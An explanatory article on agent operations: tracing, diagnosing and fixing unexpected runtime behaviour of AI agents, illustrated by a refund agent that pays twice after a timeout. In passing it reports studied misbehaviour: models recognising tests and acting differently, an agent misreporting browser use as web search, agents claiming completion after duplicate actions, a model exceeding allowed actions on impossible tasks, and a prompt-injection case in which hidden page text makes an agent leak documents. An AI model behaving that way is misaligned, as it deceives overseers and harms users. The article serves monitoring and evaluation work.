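# How to observe, analyse and correct unexpected runtime behaviour in agentic AI systems

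## Agents, runs and behaviour that appears only at runtime

An agentic AI system is a program in which a large language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools, such as a database query, a web search or a payment. Companies use these systems to write software, answer customers and handle office routines. In use, these systems sometimes do things that nobody saw in testing. Engineers then have to record what happened, find the cause, make a change and check that it helped. This work is known as AgentOps, short for agent operations, after the operations teams that keep ordinary software running.

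### The loop, the harness and the memory

A language model takes in text and outputs text. Running it in a loop turns it into an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a message without a tool call, which ends the turn. The model therefore never acts on files or other systems directly, and its only information about the task so far is the text in its prompt.

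Engineers call the program around the model the harness. It includes the prompts, tool definitions, memory handling, control logic and any checks. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. A fault can be in either part, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" always tests both together.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides an agent's memory into short-term memory (the context window, which is the limited amount of text the model can process in one call), working memory (a scratchpad for notes) and long-term memory (a database that outlasts the task). When a conversation exceeds a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which can leave out details. The harness retrieves records from long-term memory that resemble the current text and adds them to the prompt.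 Two customers who send the same request a week apart may therefore trigger different prompts, because other tasks have added records in between.

Many systems divide the work among several agents. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refund service in which a planning agent splits up each request, a policy agent decides whether the customer qualifies, a tool agent calls the payment interface and a verifier checks the result. The policy agent reaches the right decision but labels one field "reason" where the interface requires "refund_reason_code", so the interface rejects the call. The error appears in the tool agent's log, although the policy agent caused it. A failure can also appear many steps after its cause. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes an outdated memory record at step 3 that leads to a failure at step 18.

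### One run of the refund agent

A run is one execution of an agentic system on one task, and a trace is the stored step-by-step record of that run. In a hypothetical example, a single refund agent handles 20,000 tasks a day for an online shop. Its makers tried it on 500 test tasks before release. A customer writes that a €40 kettle arrived broken.

1. The harness builds the prompt, and the model requests the order record.
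2. The order tool returns the record: one kettle, €40, delivered last week.
3. The model requests the refund policy, and the harness appends it. Broken goods qualify.
4. The model requests a refund of €40 through the payment tool.
5. The payment service pays the €40, but its reply takes longer than the harness waits. The harness appends the word "timeout" to the prompt.
6. The model requests the same refund again.
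7. The payment service pays another €40 and replies in time.
8. The model writes to the customer that the refund has gone through, and the run ends.

The customer now has €80. This happens in 1 task of 2,000, or about ten times a day. The mistake is at step 6, and it's easy to make because a timeout shows only that no answer came. If the payment had failed, the second request would have been right. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes how a retry risks a duplicate, while not retrying may leave the task undone.

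Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents get this wrong, using six simulated services and a hidden ledger of every action that took effect. When an action had gone through and only the acknowledgement was lost, frontier models instructed to act exactly once duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked whether it had taken effect before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. Checking was little help when the first request was still on its way, because the check found nothing, so the agent repeated the request and both took effect. Frontier models produced duplicates in 56% of these episodes. Li planted the faults, so these rates are per fault and can't be compared with the refund agent's 1 in 2,000 tasks. In 90% of all episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, as in the message at step 8.

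Whether a repeat does harm also depends on the tool. Some services accept an idempotency key, a label sent with a request so that the service acts on each label only once. The refund agent doesn't send one. When Li offered such keys for every action, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

### Three ways for behaviour to stay out of the tests

Runtime-only behaviour is behaviour that appears in operation but not in pre-release tests. The term covers three situations that need different responses.

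Sometimes a behaviour could have appeared in testing but happened not to. An agent can take different steps on the same input, so a task that passes once may fail the next time. Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025) conclude in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* that a test suite that executes every path through the code may still not cover every relevant behaviour. The refund agent's double refund is an example if the payment tool in its test environment can time out after paying, as the real one does. If 1 in 2,000 tasks results in a double refund, a set of 500 would produce 0.25 on average, so the tests would probably show none. More test runs would eventually expose the fault.

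More runs are useless if the tests lack the conditions that trigger the behaviour. If developers test with a simulated payment tool that always answers promptly, even half a million tasks won't reveal behaviour triggered by a slow reply. Li reviewed earlier benchmarks for tool failures and found none that tracked whether an action reported as failed had taken effect. The missing condition can be as small as a change in wording. Liu and Lu varied only the description of a spare key in GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt. The model reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions with one wording and in 10 of 40 with another.

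*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports cases of this kind from a live personal-assistant system. One component searched three locations for a file that the live installation kept in a fourth, so it ran in a cruder fallback mode for five days without anyone noticing. Its tests still passed because the test files relied on the same wrong assumption about the location. Wu documents 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in a system with 4,286 unit tests (small automatic checks of single pieces of code). People reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. Wu selected incidents during which the automatic indicators showed no problem, so the study can't establish how often tests miss failures in general, but it is better evidence about who notices the failures that tests miss.

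The third possibility is that the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It scored their answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each closed-source family the newest model scored highest. These scores measure recognition when a model is asked, and a model that recognises a test may not behave differently. The evidence that recognition affects behaviour comes from other work the paper cites, in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognition and saw safety-relevant behaviour change. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) treats this as a validity problem,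 because results from test-like conditions may not carry over to deployment. Adding more runs or a wider range of faults is not enough if the model can still tell that it is in a test.

The categories can overlap. For example, a payment tool that never fails is a missing condition and may also be a clue that the shop isn't real.

### Unexpected behaviour and failure

Plenty of unexpected behaviour is harmless. The refund agent might read the policy before the order, or look up the same order twice and take a second or two longer. Some unexpected behaviour is welcome. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution. A real airline might object to this. An unusual trace is therefore worth investigating, but someone still has to decide whether the behaviour is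 a fault.

A run can also go wrong and still end with the right answer. Moshkovich, Mulian and colleagues (2025) published 30 logged runs of an agentic calculator in *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking*. The calculator got 21 answers right, but only 7 runs were free of issues. In one run, its own checking module rejected a correct intermediate result, though the system still reached the correct total. Grading only the answers would have missed the problems in at least 14 runs. The team chose the runs to show a variety of problems, so the proportions don't generalise to other systems.

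The gap can do more harm when an agent takes real actions. Wang and colleagues ran 32 tasks three times each, including order updates, and planted a wrong decision in 72 of the 96 runs. In one setting, a repair step that started whenever the final check failed raised the share of correct end states from 25% to 99%. The share of runs without an unsafe operation stayed at 50%, because the agent had already changed the wrong order before the repair started. A double refund that the shop later recovers is the same kind of event.

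### What ordinary monitoring takes for granted

The tools that operations teams use to monitor software work well under certain assumptions. In its guidance on observability for AI systems, Microsoft lists several: code follows predetermined paths, inputs have a fixed format, and one request leads to one outcome. When these hold, response times, error counts and traffic volumes give a fair picture of a system's health.

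Agents break each of these assumptions. The model picks the path during the run. Its input is whatever the harness has put together, which may include web pages and emails from strangers. Trouble can also build up over many exchanges that each look harmless. In Microsoft's example, a research agent fetches a page with hidden instructions and passes the text to an email agent, which forwards confidential documents to outsiders without any call failing or any alarm going off.

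A further assumption is that a successful call has done the right thing. Web services report success with the code 200, but that code is not evidence that an agent acted correctly. Wang and colleagues describe a scheduling agent told to keep a patient's appointment until it has confirmed a new one. The agent cancels first, then finds no free slot. Every call up to that point may have returned a success code, even though the calls were in the wrong order. For the refund agent, ordinary monitoring would show a timeout followed by a successful retry, which looks like a healthy recovery.

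Response times and error counts remain useful because agents also suffer outages, but they leave out much of an agent's behaviour. Observability is the degree to which people can work out what happened inside a system from the data it records. For an agent, that data must also include what the model read, which tools it called with which values, and what the tools returned.

### IBM's six-stage pipeline

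Moshkovich and Zeltyn, both at IBM Research, organise the work of observing, analysing and correcting unexpected agent behaviour into a six-stage pipeline. Their example is an agent that does the work of a site reliability engineer, keeping computer services running, and has trouble with a new diagnostic tool.

| Stage | What happens in it | The diagnostic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observe behaviour | Software records model calls, tool calls, database queries, human input and messages between agents | Traces show inconsistent use of the new tool |
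| Collect metrics | The records become numbers: cost, delay, frequency of tool calls, success rates | One task often yields incomplete outputs |
| Detect issues | Automatic analysis flags failed tasks, faulty components, values beyond a threshold and shifts in pattern | Failures on that task are rising |
| Identify root cause | Analysis links the symptom to a prompt, a tool, coordination between agents or an outside influence | Inaccurate instructions in the prompt, and misuse of the tool |
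| Recommend | The system proposes a change to prompts, workflow, tools or retry rules | A clearer prompt |
| Automate | The system applies the change when confidence is high | The system extends the agent's prompt and keeps monitoring to check the fix |

Moshkovich and Zeltyn illustrate their framework with an example but report no experiment, so they give no figures for how often any stage would succeed. The example is also an easy one, because the diagnostic agent's outputs are visibly incomplete and its failures are increasing, and the detection stage could catch either sign. The refund agent's outputs look complete, and its double refunds hold steady at 1 in 2,000, so a search for rising failure rates would miss them. To find them, someone would first have to think of counting refunds per order.

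The last stage is the most contentious. In the earlier IBM study, Moshkovich and colleagues surveyed 38 practitioners, most of them in research departments. Only 16% of respondents would trust a system to intervene automatically in an agent's behaviour.

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing such a pipeline in 96 runs, though theirs has four stages: monitoring, detection, locating the cause and repair. They counted a run as passed if the end state was right and the agent had done nothing unsafe on the way. Without intervention, 25% passed. Repair after the end of the run raised the pass rate to 50%, and detection that could interrupt a run midway raised it to 85.4%. Locating the cause added two more runs, for 87.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gain over late repair therefore came from catching the fault before the agent acted on it. The detector caught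 all 72 planted faults and raised no false alarms on the 24 clean runs, partly because the researchers had decided beforehand what could go wrong.

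## Why testing before release misses behaviour

Developers who test an agent before release rarely know what will go wrong. They have a set of tasks, a test environment and limited time. Seven causes can keep behaviours hidden under these conditions. Developers can find some of these behaviours by running the same tests more times and others by using a different kind of test, but a few will appear only in operation.

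### Too few test runs

Suppose the refund agent's makers drew their 500 test tasks at random from real traffic and ran them against a payment tool that behaves exactly like the real one. Each task then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending in a double refund. The chance that none of the 500 does is

(1 − 1/2000)^500 ≈ 0.78.

So even with perfectly realistic tests, the makers would miss the fault 78% of the time. In operation, the agent completes 500 tasks in 36 minutes and has roughly a 1 in 22,000 chance of going a whole day without issuing a double refund.

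The makers would need to run about 6,000 test tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one double refund. As a rule of thumb, the number of runs needed is about 3/p for an event with probability p. By the same rule, if 500 runs produce no double refunds, the makers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/500, or 0.6%. With 20,000 tasks a day, that rate would still allow up to 120 double refunds daily.

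Running more tests solves this problem if someone counts refunds in the results and the fault isn't too rare. Many companies can afford six thousand runs. But *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) points out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a test of 1 million. It suggests that future work could sample risky cases more heavily and then correct the estimate for the skew. The refund agent's makers could do this with orders from hours when the payment service is busy.

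### Conditions missing from the test environment

The rate of double refunds is how often a payment goes through but times out, multiplied by how often the agent then repeats it. If the timeout happens in 1 task in 500 and the agent repeats the request in one case out of four, the result is the 1 in 2,000. In a test where a stand-in for the payment tool always answers promptly, the timeout never happens, so the double refund doesn't either.

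The developers can also raise the first number to 1 by making the stand-in pay and then time out on every task. Twenty such tests have a 99.7% chance of producing at least one repeated refund (1 − 0.75^20), so they are more likely to reveal the fault than 6,000 tasks from ordinary traffic. But they measure only the second number, which is how often the agent repeats a refund after a timeout. To work out how many customers the fault affects, the developers still need to know how often real payments time out.

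It is hard to know which conditions to include in a test. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI describe a dilemma in testing agents whose runs can include hundreds of tool calls. Developers often can't recreate the outside systems exactly as they were, but letting an unreleased model act on the live ones could cause the damage they are trying to predict. The researchers also note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a test environment in which every tool works will probably miss some of that misbehaviour.

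Researchers reran real ChatGPT conversations to predict how often GPT-5.4 would show certain behaviours in production. One was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses but found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the test set-up and the production system, even though the users' messages were real.

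Missing conditions therefore call for different tests. Observation in operation is how developers learn of the conditions that nobody thought to include.

### Randomness in the model's output

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score z for every token it knows. The program that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

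p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

T is a setting called temperature. Take the refund agent just after the timeout, and pretend that it has only two options: to read the order record again or to repeat the refund. If the first option scores 1.1 higher, the agent repeats the refund 25% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 10% of the time at 0.5. At zero the program always takes the highest-scoring option, so the repeats vanish. (Real choices stretch over several tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.)

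A low temperature makes an agent more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. If repeating the refund had scored higher, the agent would have repeated it every time at temperature zero. Developers who test at temperature zero and release at 1 can also miss the fault, even if they plant a timeout in the test.

Outputs can differ between runs even at temperature zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model's scores result from billions of such operations. Servers usually process several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change how the software groups its sums. The same prompt may therefore get very slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. This rarely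 matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and all later text builds on that token. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed only controls how tokens are drawn from the scores.

In an agent, one different token can lead to a different tool call, which changes the prompt for every later step. Moshkovich and colleagues found that the steps their calculator took on identical input varied widely, even for sums it answered consistently.

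Running each test several times helps developers catch intermittent mistakes, provided that they use the same settings as they will after release. An agent that makes a mistake on a task one time in four will pass a single test of that task 75% of the time, but will pass five in a row only 24% of the time.

### Models that recognise tests

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own behaviour came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each conventional test suite as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

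That is a cleaner separation than Li and colleagues measured in their benchmark, but the materials differ, and such scores are sensitive to that. In one of their experiments, 11% of the variation in the answers depended on which model had written the real-use transcript. They also treat a model's ability to spot a test when asked as an upper bound on its ability to notice one unprompted.

Models recognise tests less often when they aren't prompted to, though this is far from rare. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by the evaluator Apollo Research that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs designed to detect scheming. Williams and colleagues studied GPT-5.2 in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of test samples, compared with 0.018% in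 production. It reasoned about how it would be graded in 62% to 76% of test samples, compared with 0.12% in production.

A model's written reasoning doesn't capture everything. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's internal activity suggested it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced this suspicion too often for the results to be reliable.

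How much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less certain. The best evidence comes from experiments that interfere with this recognition. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which found that misaligned behaviour rose moderately when researchers damped one internal signal linked to recognising tests, while random changes had much smaller effects. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that recognition had increased significantly in the later Claude Sonnet 5 but had so far produced "only modest behavioral effects".

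*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, found a larger difference for one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation. In one of the unsafe episodes, the model reasoned that the scene was a simulated test and that refusing to pour a liquid might be the right answer, then poured it anyway.

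The direction of the effect depends on the kind of test the model suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it suspected a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it suspected a test of its limits. Tests can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

A good test result is hard to interpret when the model may have recognised the test. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond what it is allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that in OpenAI's honeypot test, which tempts the model with a forbidden shortcut, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the cases. Astra may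 well be better behaved, but its 0% result doesn't show whether it behaves better or is better at recognising tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) itself warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Test recognition is probably a minor cause of the refund agent's error. The agent repeats a payment because it misreads a timeout, and knowing that it was being tested wouldn't tell it that the money had gone out. Recognition matters more for behaviour that a model has learned graders dislike. Running more tests of the same kind repeats the same bias, but more believable tests can reduce it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that recognition depends on whether the task is plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario is, so developers may gain more from choosing a task that somebody would want done than from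 adding convincing names and file paths. Observing the model in operation avoids most of the problem, because models seldom mistake real use for a test.

### Long runs

The prompt grows with every step, so by step 60 most of what the model reads may be its own earlier output and the replies to it. If there are two plausible actions at each of 40 steps, a run can take about a trillion different paths, and short test tasks cover only the early steps of those paths.

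There are fewer direct measurements of this cause than of the others. Moshkovich and colleagues list the influence of earlier steps among the reasons why long interactions are unpredictable, but they didn't measure it separately. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides a useful comparison. A single agent handled all the calls to a fully booked clinic, and had to fit in urgent patients before a deadline and find new appointments for the patients it displaced. Each urgent patient gave all the important facts in one call in half of the scenarios, while the facts arrived over two to five calls in the rest.

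Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded with 88.7% of patients when it received all the facts at once and 59.6% when it received them in pieces. GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 89.9% to 70.2%, while Claude Opus 5 did about equally well either way. For some models, then, a test that supplies everything at once overstates how well they perform. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a longer run from that of having to connect scattered facts, but agents in real offices face both.

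Some evidence points the other way. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns of a conversation didn't noticeably improve their forecasts over simulating one. They were forecasting the behaviour of a chat assistant, though, and the result may not hold for an agent that changes files or moves money, because those actions alter the situation it will face later.

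With long-term memory, an agent's behaviour can also depend on its earlier tasks. Tests often start with an empty memory, but the refund agent would handle 600,000 tasks in a month. If it kept notes, a few entries saying that a retry had worked after a timeout could make it more likely to retry. Developers can write longer tests and start them with copies of a memory that has been in use for a while. They still can't test a trillion possible courses, so they depend on watching real runs for the rest.

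### Several agents together

Developers may test a model alone and then deploy it as a team of agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to one agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. All agents in a team ran on the same Claude model, and the programmers could not message each other.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 a patient. These goals conflict by design. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% means treating at least 27 of them at $4,000 each, which averages at least $1,080 across all 100 patients. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per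 model and looked at which goal the programs missed.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when the team wrote it than when the single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second job, writing a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a test of the single agent nor a test of the team on the other job would have predicted these results.

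Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts, ran the assembled program on real data less often than single agents did, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they noticed missed patients. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and attempted a fix, the difference shrank to 4 points. The evidence for this explanation is weaker on the recommender, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one programmer who had the authority to fix any file.

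Those teams shared a goal, but Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that work for different people and compete for something scarce. They compared one agent serving all users with a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could message each other. The first two rows of the table show the value achieved as a share of the best possible plan's value, and the third shows the share of urgent patients handled successfully.

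| Shared resource | One agent for everyone: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 | One agent per user: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Queue for adding code changes before a deadline | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |

Behaviour also changed with team size. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% as the computing-budget teams grew from four agents to sixteen, so a trial with four agents would have been a poor guide to how sixteen would behave.

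In a fourth setting, personal assistants put together a shared food order or booking, and one user had a special request. The request was sent to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of completed team runs, but it entered that agent's prompt in time in only 47% to 67%. The final order honoured the request in 56% to 68% of runs when it was in the prompt and in 19% to 36% when it wasn't. The researchers then reran failed Opus 5 episodes with a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. This rescued 73% of them, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. Testing any one assistant alone would not have exposed this fault, because it lay in the timing between assistants.

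Agents can also fail as a group because they are too alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running on the model Sol completed an average of 6.0 of eight jobs when they all saw the same information. Giving each agent a different private number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Overall, agents chose the most popular option almost equally often with different numbers (158 of 216) and with a common one (160 of 216), so statistics on individual choices would have shown no difference.

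More single-agent tests do not help with any of this. Developers need to test the assembled system at its real size and on its own task. When the other agents belong to customers or other companies, nobody can assemble the whole system before release, so developers can only observe it in operation.

### Changes after release

Test results apply to the system as it was on the day of the test. If the payment service slows down and timeouts become twice as common, the refund agent will make about 20 double refunds a day instead of 10, even though nobody has changed the agent. A new model can also change behaviour, and a more capable one isn't necessarily safer in the same role. Replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Mythos Preview in the sepsis team would have widened the gap between the team and a single agent from about 1 point to 59.

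Users change as well. Williams and colleagues note that next month's traffic may differ from last month's because of new applications, world events, new third-party tools and the seasons. They also measured rates of misbehaviour across four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. For the median category, the rate varied more during the life of one release than between one release and the next. The change of model mattered more only in the categories with the largest swings. OpenAI also adjusted its standing instructions to the models during this period, so users were not the only source of variation. Even so, a developer who looks for new behaviour only when the model changes will miss much of it.

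Repeating the same tests on a schedule can reveal a change in the model, and a change in a tool if the tests call the real tool. A simulated payment service, for example, will keep responding quickly even if the real one slows down. Developers can add new kinds of request to the tests only after someone has noticed them in operation, which requires records of live runs.

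## Recording what an agent does

An engineer can find out why the refund agent paid a customer twice only if code in the system recorded the run as it happened. Instrumentation means adding such code. In Moshkovich and colleagues' survey of 38 practitioners, 77% struggled to diagnose root causes, and 60% found that their analytics tools didn't meet their needs.

### Spans, parent links and context propagation

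A span records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. It contains a name, start and end times, its own identifier and the identifier of the trace it belongs to. It usually also contains the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. The instrumentation code opens the span just before the operation and closes it just after.

A viewer can use the parent links to arrange a run's spans as a tree. *Inside the LLM Call*, a guide from OpenTelemetry, the open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, shows such a tree for a coding assistant. One span covers the whole agent, and each model call and tool call has its own child span. If the assistant takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question, an engineer can check whether the time was spent on the model, a slow tool or a series of retries.

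Within one program, the instrumentation can keep track of which span is open. The payment service runs on another machine and has no access to that information, so the harness sends the identifiers of the trace and the current span with its request, and the payment service copies them into its own span. This is called context propagation. On the web, the identifiers usually travel in a header called traceparent, which has 32 characters for the trace, 16 for the parent span and a flag for whether the caller is keeping the trace. If a service along the way drops the header, later spans start a new trace. Each trace looks complete, so it is easy to miss that the two belong together.

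Parent links show which operation started which, but not where information came from. If the planner in the four-agent refund service described earlier started both the policy agent and the tool agent, their spans are siblings in the tree. Only the recorded messages then connect the mislabelled field to the failed call. Tracing information through memory is harder, because another run may have written the misleading entry weeks before. OpenTelemetry lets a span link to a span in a different trace, but this works only if each memory entry includes the identifier of the run that wrote it.

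Programs normally send a span when the operation it records ends. If the harness crashes in the middle of a payment, the span for that payment may never arrive. A separate log entry written before each payment ensures that there is still a record of the attempt.

### What to record at each step

| Record | What an engineer can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Full input of each model call | Whether the harness left out, shortened or altered something |
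| Full output, and why the model stopped | What the model requested, and whether a length limit cut it off |
| Name and version of the agent | Which of several agents acted |
| Tool arguments and result | Whether two refunds were for the same order, and what the model learned from each call |
| Memory entries read and written | Whether an old note encouraged a retry |
| Versions of the model, prompt and tools | Whether the behaviour began with a change to one of them |

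The versions matter because some causes of unexpected behaviour exist before a run begins. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts faulty preparation, such as a bad prompt, among an agent system's anomalies, whereas ordinary services run for long periods without a comparable phase. The record needs both the model name in the request and the one in the response, because a provider may answer a request for "gpt-4" with a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613".

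Saving the full input of every model call stores the same text repeatedly, because the harness sends the whole prompt again at each call. If each call adds one unit of text, the inputs of n calls take up n(n + 1)/2 units, although only n are new. A run with 5 calls takes up 15 units instead of 5, and a run with 100 calls takes up 5,050 instead of 100. The harness can avoid this repetition by saving each message once and keeping a list of message identifiers for each call. If it replaces old messages with a shorter version, as Codex does, it has to save the shorter version too, or the reconstructed prompt won't match what the model read.

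OpenTelemetry's fields may not satisfy an auditor. The newsletter TinyFish points out that they identify which agent ran, but not who authorised it to act or under what constraints. A company that needs this information has to add it.

### The double refund as a trace

The table shows the refund agent's failed run, assuming that the harness waits ten seconds for a reply and that both the harness and the payment service send spans. Times are in seconds from the start of the run.

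| Span | Parent | Operation | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | Run refund agent | 0.0–18.4 | Order 7731: kettle arrived broken |
| B | A | Model call | 0.0–1.2 | Requests the order record |
| C | A | Tool: order | 1.2–1.5 | Result: one kettle, €40, delivered last week |
| D | A | Model call | 1.5–2.6 | Requests the refund policy |
| E | A | Tool: policy | 2.6–2.8 | Result: broken goods qualify |
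| F | A | Model call | 2.8–4.1 | Requests a refund of €40 |
| G | A | Tool: refund | 4.1–14.1 | Arguments: order 7731, €40. Result: "timeout" |
| H | G | Payment service | 4.2–14.9 | Pays €40 at 5.0 |
| I | A | Model call | 14.1–15.3 | Input ends in "timeout". Requests a refund of €40 |
| J | A | Tool: refund | 15.3–16.8 | Arguments: order 7731, €40. Result: "paid" |
| K | J | Payment service | 15.4–16.7 | Pays €40 at 16.2 |
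| L | A | Model call | 16.8–18.4 | Tells the customer that the refund has gone through |

The cause is easy to see when all the fields are present. The payment service issued the refund at 5.0 seconds, but the model received only "timeout" and requested the refund again. Span H also ends after its parent G, which suggests that the harness stopped waiting before the service finished. The arguments of G and J contain no idempotency key, so the service could not detect that the second request was a duplicate.

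The most important field is the tool result in G, which the harness copied into the input of I. If the word "timeout" were missing from both places, the agent would seem to pay twice for no reason, and an engineer would probably look for a fault in the refund policy or the prompt. Without the arguments, the engineer couldn't tell whether the two refunds were for the same order. If H were missing, the trace would show only the apparently healthy recovery that ordinary monitoring would report.

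H is also the span the shop is least likely to get. If an outside company runs the payment service, it probably won't send its spans to the shop. The shop then has to download a list of completed payments and match them to the traces by order number.

### OpenTelemetry and its conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry consists of programming interfaces, software libraries, a protocol for sending data, instrumentation, semantic conventions and tools such as the Collector, which receives monitoring data and passes it on (OpenTelemetry, 2026). The semantic conventions are agreed names and meanings for the data fields, so the same search can work on data from different libraries, even if people instrumented them independently.

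Two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means, as Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a blog post for the software vendor TrueFoundry. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI therefore define operations such as "invoke_agent", "chat", "execute_tool" and "plan", with fields for each.

These conventions are in use but unfinished. In 2025, Moshkovich and Zeltyn found no widely adopted conventions for tracing agents. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions from the main collection to a separate repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* now directs readers there. When Wang checked the new repository on 21 August 2026, it was still labelled "Development" and had no official release, so field names can still change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in five successive versions up to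 May 2026, including one that replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". A dashboard that searches for the old name would miss newer data without reporting an error.

A company may also receive old and new names at the same time. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says existing instrumentation should keep using the old version of the conventions by default until the user opts in to the new one. Engineers using the conventions should therefore pin the version, record its number with each trace and test their searches before upgrading.

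Software makers are already adding support before the final version is released. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced traces for the company's managed agents, API and developer kits in October. The feature is in public beta, according to Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026). OpenTelemetry's guide lists exports from VS Code Copilot, Codex and Claude Code.

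Instrumentation for agent frameworks is still patchy. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* explains that some frameworks have it built in while others depend on outside tools. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that writing instrumentation for a new framework takes considerable engineering time. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work. Engineers review the agents' plan and code, and a program called Weaver checks the resulting data against the GenAI semantic conventions.

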